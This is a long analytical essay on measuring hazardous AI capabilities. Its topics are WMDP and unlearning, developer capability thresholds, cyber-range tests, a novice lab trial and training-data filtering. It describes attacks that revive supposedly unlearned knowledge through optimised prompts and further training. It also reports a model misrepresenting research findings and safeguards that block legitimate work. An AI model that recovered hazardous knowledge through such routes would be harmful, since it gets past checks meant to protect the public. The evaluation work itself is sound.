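Even a question set without shortcuts might mostly measure a model's general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined this possibility for WMDP and many other safety tests. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, common sense and medical questions. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results that varied most between models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's general ability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. For the 21 models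 with estimates of training compute, they repeated the comparison using compute instead of the ability score.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Computer security | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the scores on some tests so that a higher number always meant a safer model. On WMDP, a model scores as safer when it gets more questions wrong. More capable models answered more of the hazardous questions correctly.

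Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing. Larger models usually do worse on it, so a company can't pass off an increase in size as a safety achievement. By contrast, the correlation was +0.812 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a company could improve its score just by making its models bigger.

But a test that is hard to misuse in advertising may still measure little that is specific to hazard. For a rough comparison, the general score captured 70.8% of the variation in the twelve general tests, so a typical one has a correlation with it of about √0.708, or 0.84. The WMDP correlations range from 0.81 to 0.88 in absolute value, even though WMDP was not used to construct the score. On these figures alone, WMDP could be another test of general ability.

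Ren and colleagues read the correlations as evidence that the potential for misuse grows as models improve. That may be true, but the same correlations would result if the questions mainly tested ordinary scientific knowledge and skill at taking exams. Either way, a regulator who knew how much compute was used to train these models would have learned little more from their WMDP scores. However, the smallest model had half a billion parameters and one of the best had 70 billion, and such a wide range tends to produce strong correlations. Among models of similar size, the correlations would probably be weaker. All of the models also date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models and heavier use of distillation made compute a less reliable guide to ability.

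Researchers can settle whether WMDP measures something distinct by changing a model, but not by comparing unaltered models. If they can lower the model's WMDP score and leave its other abilities intact, the questions must measure something more specific than general ability.

### What a low score after unlearning shows

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Li and colleagues developed a method called RMU, which trains the model on hazardous and ordinary text at the same time. It minimises

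L = L_forget + α × L_retain,

where L_forget is small when hazardous text produces large, random activity inside the model, L_retain is small when ordinary text produces the same activity as before, and α sets the balance between the two. The table gives results for Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters. MMLU is a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
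|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP computer security | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| MMLU college biology | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| MMLU virology | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| MMLU college computer science | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| MMLU computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.6% | 70.6% |

WMDP measures something that general ability tests don't, because unlearning lowered the biology score by 45 points but the overall MMLU score by only 2. However, it seems to measure knowledge of a subject more than hazard. The model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, most of which is harmless and useful, and this loss barely changed the overall MMLU score. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

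After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on biology, well below the 46% that anyone could get by always picking the longest answer. A model that had lost only the facts could still have used cues like answer length, so the lower score suggests that RMU disrupts the model's handling of the whole topic, including its ability to take a test on it. Consistent with this, an unlearned version of Yi-34B produced gibberish when Li and colleagues attacked it with automatically generated prompts, even after 2,500 rounds of optimisation. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 rounds. They tried this with only two prompts, however.

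They also checked whether the model still contained answers that it didn't express. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. This makes it less likely that the knowledge remained in a form that a linear probe could easily detect, but it could still have been stored in a more complicated form.

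Further training is a harder test of unlearning. When Li and colleagues trained a model unlearned with RMU on the hazardous security documents, its score on the WMDP security questions recovered. They say that RMU therefore doesn't reduce the risk from models whose weights are public. The documents covered the same subject as the questions, so it is unclear whether the training revived the old knowledge or taught it again.

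An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues separates the two explanations, though for Circuit Breaking and not RMU. They trained their models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The models treated with Circuit Breaking quickly regained their scores on the hazardous questions. Models trained without the hazardous documents did not improve, so the articles can't have supplied the answers. The Circuit Breaking models must have kept much of the knowledge despite their low scores.

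A low score can also mislead when the model really does lack the knowledge, because users can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. Models trained on filtered data did well with the summary. Models with Circuit Breaking resisted even then, but no model resisted once attackers combined further training with the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is weaker for a task that involves finding and connecting many papers, because that work may be most of the help the model provides.

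Barnett and Thiergart's condition for clearing a model is that success at the proxy must be necessary for the dangerous task. WMDP fails this condition whenever the model has a search tool, because even if the task requires the knowledge, the model doesn't have to carry it in its weights. A low score supports only the narrower conclusion that this version of the model, without documents or further training, can't recall the material well enough to choose the right answers.

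Unlearning researchers therefore shouldn't simply aim for the lowest possible score. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* treats lower WMDP accuracy as better, and reports that its method beats RMU on both biology and computer security, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Treating lower as better makes sense down to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. But a model that got only 10% of 1,273 questions right would need information about the correct answers to avoid them so often.

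### From knowledge to laboratory skill

Recalling facts is only part of what an attacker would need, and some newer tests try to measure practical skill. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were WMDP, LAB-Bench from the research organisation FutureHouse, and the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics.

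| Test | What it asks about | State in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Textbook-style knowledge close to hazardous subjects | Largely saturated |
| LAB-Bench | General biology research, including laboratory protocols, genetic sequences and figures | Largely saturated |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Finding out why a virology experiment went wrong, often from text and images together | Best models above the expert average, with room to improve |

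A test is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On most of the public biology tests, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025.

Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than the other two. It covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists acquire through experience and seldom write down, and it concentrates on work with animal viruses. SecureBio also tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. (The format differs from WMDP's, so this figure isn't comparable with the 25% chance level there.)

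LAB-Bench looks more practical than WMDP, but its makers built it to test whether AI could assist ordinary biologists and didn't select questions for hazard. In one part, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make at the bench, and they note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP covers hazardous subjects, but many of its questions remind Ho and Berg of a science quiz. They suggest its makers were thinking more of unlearning than of laboratory work.

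Ho and Berg consider a low score on tests like these a good sign and a high score ambiguous. They give more weight to high scores on the virology test because it is so difficult and so close to real work, but they remain sceptical of inferring from any question set that a model would help an amateur. Critics of such inferences stress that an amateur would also need hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which written questions hardly measure. Ho and Berg accept both points but think people may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since virologists themselves don't seem to treat it as much more important than other obstacles. They think settling the matter would probably take trials in which people do physical laboratory work.

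A low score on the virology test is less reassuring than Ho and Berg suggest. Practicing experts got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, so competent laboratory work can't require a high score. A model that scored 15% might still know enough to help a beginner with the routine problems that such a difficult test leaves out. An easier test would be a better basis for clearing the model, provided that the test covered those problems and the evaluators had ruled out shortcuts and hidden knowledge.

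## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Developers of the most advanced AI models use capability thresholds to decide how strongly to protect those models. A test score alone can't show that a model has reached a threshold, because somebody has to judge how much a model with that score would help a person trying to cause harm.

The process starts with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI model and what they might do with it. The developer then sets out, usually in words, how much help from the model would call for stronger safeguards. It tests the model for skills an attacker would need (indicator tests) and asks experts to look for dangerous abilities (red teaming). At Anthropic, specialists then write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*,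 an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and recommends safeguards. Outside organisations run or grade some of the tests, but the companies draw the overall conclusions from the results.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

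Anthropic states what numerical results it would consider notable on the indicator tests, but neither definition contains a number. The table gives the results for two models released in 2026, Mythos 5 (June) and Mythos 5.1 (September).

| Test relevant to CB-1 | Notable result | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
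| Virology Capabilities Test | At least 0.221, the expert average | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| DNA-screening test | Success for all 10 targets | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos 5 missed two of the four marks, yet Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic gave more weight to the experts' findings and to the model's general strength compared with earlier models already in that category. It attributed the model's score of 0.77, lower than an older model's 0.81, to shorter answers that often left out small steps that earn points. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that a model's writing style can affect whether it meets a numerical threshold.

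Small differences in scores can also come from the testing software. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing their order. Their classification didn't change because both were far above the expert average. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that it will drop the DNA-screening test. The test's automatic grading can reject designs that might work, which can lead to false clearances, and accept designs that would not, which can lead to false alarms.

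CB-2 depends much more on human judgement. Experts test a model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, which means it saves experts meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, comparing it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. That fits Anthropic's conclusion that its models are below CB-2, but ratings from three chemists who disagree this much are weak evidence.

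The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

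Generalists finished in the top two places among the six teams, and Anthropic read this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But the ranking could easily be luck, since generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. In a repeat with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists scored marginally higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

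Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of success. But the model rarely produced original ideas, and it carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic cited the same two weaknesses in September, along with misrepresented research findings and poorly calibrated technical advice.

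This argument clears a model by showing that it lacks something necessary, which is the right way to clear one. But the evidence comes mostly from a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic uses so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version of Mythos 5.1 than in the released one. If so, the tests understate the released model's ability, which makes a false clearance more likely. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence.

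### Clearing a model by comparison with a stronger one

Anthropic may skip expensive studies when a new model does not advance the frontier, meaning that the company already has a more capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that, overall, the model did not advance the frontier. In July, Anthropic likewise described Opus 5 as not more capable overall than Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards.

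Such comparisons use general ability as an aggregate proxy for dangerous ability, which is sound only if the weaker model is also weaker at every dangerous skill. In one of Anthropic's tests relevant to CB-2, a model has to predict and design the behaviour of RNA sequences. In September Anthropic named Opus 5 as the previous best model on this test, ahead of Mythos 5. The gap seems to have been small, but the result shows that a model can lead on a relevant skill without being stronger overall.

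Comparing models test by test is safer than comparing their average scores, because an average can hide a high score on one test. When Anthropic assessed how well Claude Sonnet 5 could do AI research, it found the model less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This kind of comparison still leaves out skills that nobody has tested.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI also has two levels for computer security, High and Critical. It will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High for computer security in February 2026.

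A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gives no numerical cut-off for this threshold, and CB-1 and CB-2 have none either.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring Astra for risky actions whenever it was used as an agent.

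By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model at the High level, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led trials, Astra broke into a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

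These results are much closer to the harm OpenAI wants to prevent than an exam score is, because the software was real and some of the flaws were new. They still leave room for judgement, because OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" systems and its account describes a browser and an operating system. Another company could ask for more examples before calling the model Critical.

### What "cannot rule out" means

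In its August announcement, OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for Astra, so that the model would get stronger protection unless evidence showed that it did not need it. The company did not claim that Astra was dangerous. Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the level of help covered by the lower of its weapons thresholds at the time, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

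This policy accepts more false alarms in return for fewer false clearances. Let p be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, A the cost of unnecessary safeguards and M the harm from leaving out necessary ones. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when

p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A/(A + M).

If a false clearance would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever p exceeds 1%. This would be the right policy even though it would add safeguards to many models that didn't need them.

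Users bear some of the harm from false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic admits that the classifiers it launched with Fable 5, programs that detect dangerous requests, put coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model sooner.

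The label also becomes less informative as more models receive it. Anthropic now treats each new Mythos model and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities by default. An outsider can't tell from the label whether a model barely raises concern or would greatly help an attacker.

Anthropic has not applied the same rule to CB-2. It found both thresholds hard to judge for Mythos 5, but treated the model as above CB-1 and below CB-2. A failure at CB-2 could do at least as much harm, so the formula justifies demanding more certainty there only if the safeguards are much more expensive. Anthropic softened the effect of its decision by restricting advanced biological research in Fable 5 and giving vetted users access to Mythos 5. But it acknowledged that a determined state could have a significant chance of stealing the model, and those restrictions would not apply to a stolen copy.

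### Thresholds that can move

A developer can change a threshold by rewording it, without appearing to change it. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes a 2026 change to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold that Anthropic calls a clarification. The earlier wording was about help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon.

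The difference could matter for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the model would probably help expert teams, which sounds close to the earlier wording. The new wording requires that a model be able to replace most world-class experts, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could not. This does not show that Anthropic changed the definition to get a particular answer, but outsiders have no fixed number they can use to check whether the threshold changed.

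Numerical thresholds have problems too, because models can outgrow them and developers can change them. Models passed the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test long ago, so that threshold no longer separates one new model from another. In June, Anthropic's threshold for "high concern" on the DNA-screening test was success by every method for at least one target. In September, it required the same for all ten targets, which is much harder.

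The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision about that model but thought the process behind it was breaking down and would not reliably lead to the right decision for later models. Part of the problem is that developers interpret their thresholds after seeing the results. Before testing, they could publish which results would lead to which decision, and ask an outside body to judge whether the results met the standard. A developer could still overrule the standard if a test proved faulty, but would have to explain why.

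### Steps completed and attacks completed

One existing outside test is a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* compares models by the average number of steps they complete and by how often they finish all 32.

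| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 |

Mythos Preview was 38% better on average, and it could complete a full attack, which no earlier model had done. A model that finishes half of its attempts and fails the rest at the start is far more dangerous than one that stops halfway every time, but both can average 16 steps.

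Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three full attacks account for 96 of those. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only a little more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the improvement in the average came from the three attempts that completed the attack.

Three successes in ten still gives only a rough estimate, since it is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The rate also depends on how much computation the testers allow. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say how it would do against well-defended ones. The result is therefore of limited use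 for a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns well-protected systems.

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated industrial site. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before its skill with industrial equipment could matter, so its failure to finish shows little about how useful it would be to someone who can do the early steps alone.

### A trial with novices

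Computer attacks can be simulated on a computer, but biological work also takes manual skill, equipment and patience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five safe tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus.

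Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the group with models reached 21 of them than in the group without.

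Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest handicap and a substantial benefit. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

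The main comparison can't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 to 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

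The trial does rule out the claim that language models of that generation turned most novices into competent virologists. Four of 77 beginners completed the sequence, which gives reasonable confidence that fewer than about 13% of such beginners would have done so under these conditions. High scores on virology questions would not have predicted this result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

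One of the models available was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. The trial slightly favors the view that this concern was a false alarm, but its results are consistent with both no effect and more than a doubling. The trial also did not measure the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and those who used them more were not more successful. Hong and colleagues expect people to get better at drawing out information from models. However, the trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

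The laboratory trial tested older models, so its results also don't transfer to the models of 2026. Anthropic ran smaller studies on Mythos 5, but they tested plans on paper, which cover less of the problem than the laboratory trial did. In one study, seven chemists who worked with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. In another, five teams each wrote a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, and reviewers found critical gaps in all five plans.

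### Measuring uplift and choosing safe tasks

Studies like these are hard to compare because each has its own tasks and its own idea of success. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a common measure, the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it.

In the trial with novices, U for the core sequence was 5.2/6.6, or 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The paper recommends adding a third condition in which the model works alone. If the model alone does as well as people using it, they may only be passing on its answers, and their own skill matters less to the risk.

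The paper also recommends that researchers decide beforehand what effect would be large enough to worry about (its example is U = 5) and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A statistically insignificant result would not count as evidence of safety. Researchers would instead have to use an equivalence test to show that the effect lay within limits they had set in advance.

By that example, the trial with novices is more reassuring than it first seems, because its interval excludes a fivefold effect, though not a twofold one. Whether the trial supports a clearance depends on the limit, which somebody has to choose before seeing the data. A fivefold limit seems too lenient for a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, because even doubling the number of capable attackers would be serious.

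The ratio has weaknesses too. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, but the second produces a hundred times as many additional successes. If nobody succeeds without the model, U becomes infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, an infinite U could easily be due to chance. If 1% of people could do a task unaided, a control group of 76 would have no successes 47% of the time, and one success in the group with the model would then make U infinite.

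None of these statistics help if the safe task is a poor substitute for the dangerous one. The paper proposes describing each task along several dimensions and using the descriptions to calculate how similar the tasks are. Researchers would first check that results on a safe task predict results on other safe tasks within a set distance, by a standard such as the R² of 0.25 mentioned earlier. They would then apply those results to tasks further away. Publishing the descriptions would let others compare their own tasks using the same measure.

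This would improve on choosing tasks by intuition, but nobody can check the final inference from safe tasks to the dangerous one. Two tasks may look alike on every dimension researchers have thought of and still differ on another that decides success. The tasks in the trial with novices closely resembled real laboratory work but left out obtaining the materials and joining the stages into one project.

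Human trials also take months, while new models appear much more often. The paper therefore suggests predicting uplift from benchmark scores, with an equation fitted to earlier trials, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passes a set level. It is sensible to use benchmark scores to decide when an expensive human trial is needed. However, fitting the equation would take many trials, and most trials so far are too small or too different from one another to combine. The equation would also be least reliable for models that help people in different ways than their predecessors did, which are the models that most need a new trial.

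## Auditing training data document by document

Capability tests and human trials need a finished model, but a developer can examine the training data before training starts and remove documents that teach hazardous material. This is a component-level audit because it assesses each document separately. One collection of web text discussed below has 410 million documents, far more than any group of experts could read, so software has to do most of the checking.

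### Lists and classifiers

An auditor who has examples of hazardous items can search for copies of them. For images, the usual technique is hashing, in which a program turns each file into a short string of characters called a hash. Auditors can share the hashes of known illegal images without sharing the images, and search a dataset for them. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so it still matches after someone resizes or compresses the file, though it occasionally matches two different pictures.

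Hash matching raises few false alarms, but like targeted analysis in chemistry, it misses everything that isn't on the list. Matching whole files works poorly for text, because anyone can restate an idea in new words. Text auditors therefore tend to search for particular terms, which catches many paraphrases but also flags harmless documents that use the same vocabulary.

The other tool is a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples and then scores each new item, often between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be hazardous. A classifier can catch an item that nobody has listed. It also misses some hazardous items and flags some harmless ones, especially when the material is unlike its training examples, and somebody has to choose the score above which an item is removed.

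### The LAION-5B images

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web. Developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. LAION, the nonprofit that published the dataset, says it filtered for illegal content before release. It also built a classifier to tag unsafe images so that users could extract a "safe" subset. It warned that harmful images might remain even in that subset.

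Some illegal images had passed the filters. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory. He used both kinds of hash to compare entries with known illegal images and found many hundreds of matches. He also used classifiers and similarity searches, which can find material that is not on any list. Outside bodies verified many of the new candidates.

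The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that researchers examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, and validated 1,008 images as CSAM. They said this was probably "a significant undercount". Fortune (2023) reported that LAION took the dataset offline.

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the links against lists from child-protection organisations and from Stanford. According to 404 Media, it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study. The second search more than doubled the count, though the additional links had already been in the dataset. LAION claimed only to have removed the suspected links that its partners knew about, and list matching cannot support a stronger claim. Because the dataset contains links rather than images, a website's owner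 could also change the image at an address after the check.

The 2,236 links were about one in every 2.6 million. Removing them all would hardly have changed an average safety score for the dataset. Random spot checks would have been little better. By the rule of thumb used earlier for AI models and food packaging, auditors would have to examine almost 8 million random links and find nothing before they could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 2.6 million.

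### A text filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues combined a list with a classifier to remove the kind of biology that WMDP covers and keep the rest.

To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers that WMDP's makers had collected, including papers behind the benchmark's biology questions. Their appendix gives the number of papers at this step as 15,231, the portion they used for training. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract scientific terms that are rare in ordinary text. The model then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. Many are highly specialised, but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which are common in harmless biology.

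A program then counted the listed terms in each document. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks. They made up 91.58% of the collection in the main phase of training.

Documents with two or more terms went to a classifier that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on 198,184 documents, including hazardous papers, general biology papers and web pages that Llama had labelled. Since the papers were all in the style of journal articles, the team also had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and popular articles. Otherwise the classifier might have missed the same material in other kinds of writing.

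The classifier reads a long document in pieces, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above the cut-off, even if the rest is harmless. The most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, largely because the list left only one document in ten for the classifier to read.

The "strong" version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. This removes about 35 million documents, or 8.42%, from the main phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that contains more science. The "weak" version filters the main phase the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removes 4.96% of documents. It replaces them with other flagged documents that the classifier passed, so that the model still trains on a similar amount of science.

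### What filtering did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered collections. They tested the models for hazardous knowledge with their two stricter sets of WMDP biology questions.

| Training data | Multiple-choice biology (hazardous) | Fill-in biology (hazardous) | MMLU, all subjects | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
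| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the fill-in questions, both filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. Corrected for guessing, the multiple-choice scores suggest that the unfiltered model could answer 24% of the questions without guessing, compared with 14% for the strongly filtered model and 12% for the weakly filtered one. Chance can move a score on 868 questions by about three percentage points, so these results can't show which filter removed more knowledge. But they suggest that discarding almost twice as many documents in the final phase, as the strong filter did, brought little benefit.

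The general scores barely fell, and the weak filter's average rose. But three of the four general tests are not specifically about science, so the average could hide a serious loss in biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored school and college biology separately. They describe the effects on general knowledge as minor.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

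### Choosing the cut-off

A developer has to balance a filter's precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, against its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it removes. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and the developer tries three cut-offs on the same classifier.

| Cut-off | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Recall | Hazardous documents left |
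|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 70% | 70% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 2,100 | 30% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 48,510 | 2% | 99% | 10 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01 catches 90 more hazardous documents but discards another 46,410 harmless ones, or about 516 for each extra hazardous document caught. Many of these harmless documents would be science texts, because those most resemble hazardous ones.

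O'Brien and colleagues faced a choice much like this. Their figures for the final phase of training show how much depends on it.

| Filter for the final phase | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| List and classifier, cut-off 0.5 | 2.02% |
| List and classifier, cut-off 0.0105 | 4.96% |
| List alone | 9.36% |

They used 0.0105 for the weak filter because it removed about 5% of the documents. They also trained a model with the 0.5 cut-off, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase, but left it out of their comparison of the filters. Including it would have been useful, because if removing less than 1% of the documents lowered hazardous knowledge just as far, most of the science that the other filters discarded could have stayed.

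The list on its own is very imprecise on ordinary web pages. To help train the classifier, Llama labelled about 75,000 pages that the list had flagged, and classed only about 8,500 (11%) as hazardous. If those pages were typical, about 31 million of the 35 million documents that the strong filter removed from the main phase were harmless by Llama's standard. The list's precision was 44% on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were hazardous. A filter can therefore be far more precise on a test set than on a real collection, where hazardous documents are much rarer.

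Choosing a cut-off, like deciding to add safeguards, implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If a classifier's score were an accurate probability that a document is hazardous, the formula used earlier for safeguards would make 0.0105 the right cut-off for a developer who thought missing a hazardous document was about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. O'Brien and colleagues did not choose their cut-off this way, and classifier scores are often poor estimates of probability. But a developer who publishes a cut-off could reasonably state the ratio it had in mind and use a labelled sample to check whether the scores are accurate probabilities.

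### Blind spots shared by the filter and the test

The listed terms came from papers that were also used to train the classifier, and some of those papers were sources for WMDP's questions. A low WMDP score after filtering therefore shows that the filter removed the material WMDP covers, but not whether it removed hazardous biology that WMDP leaves out.

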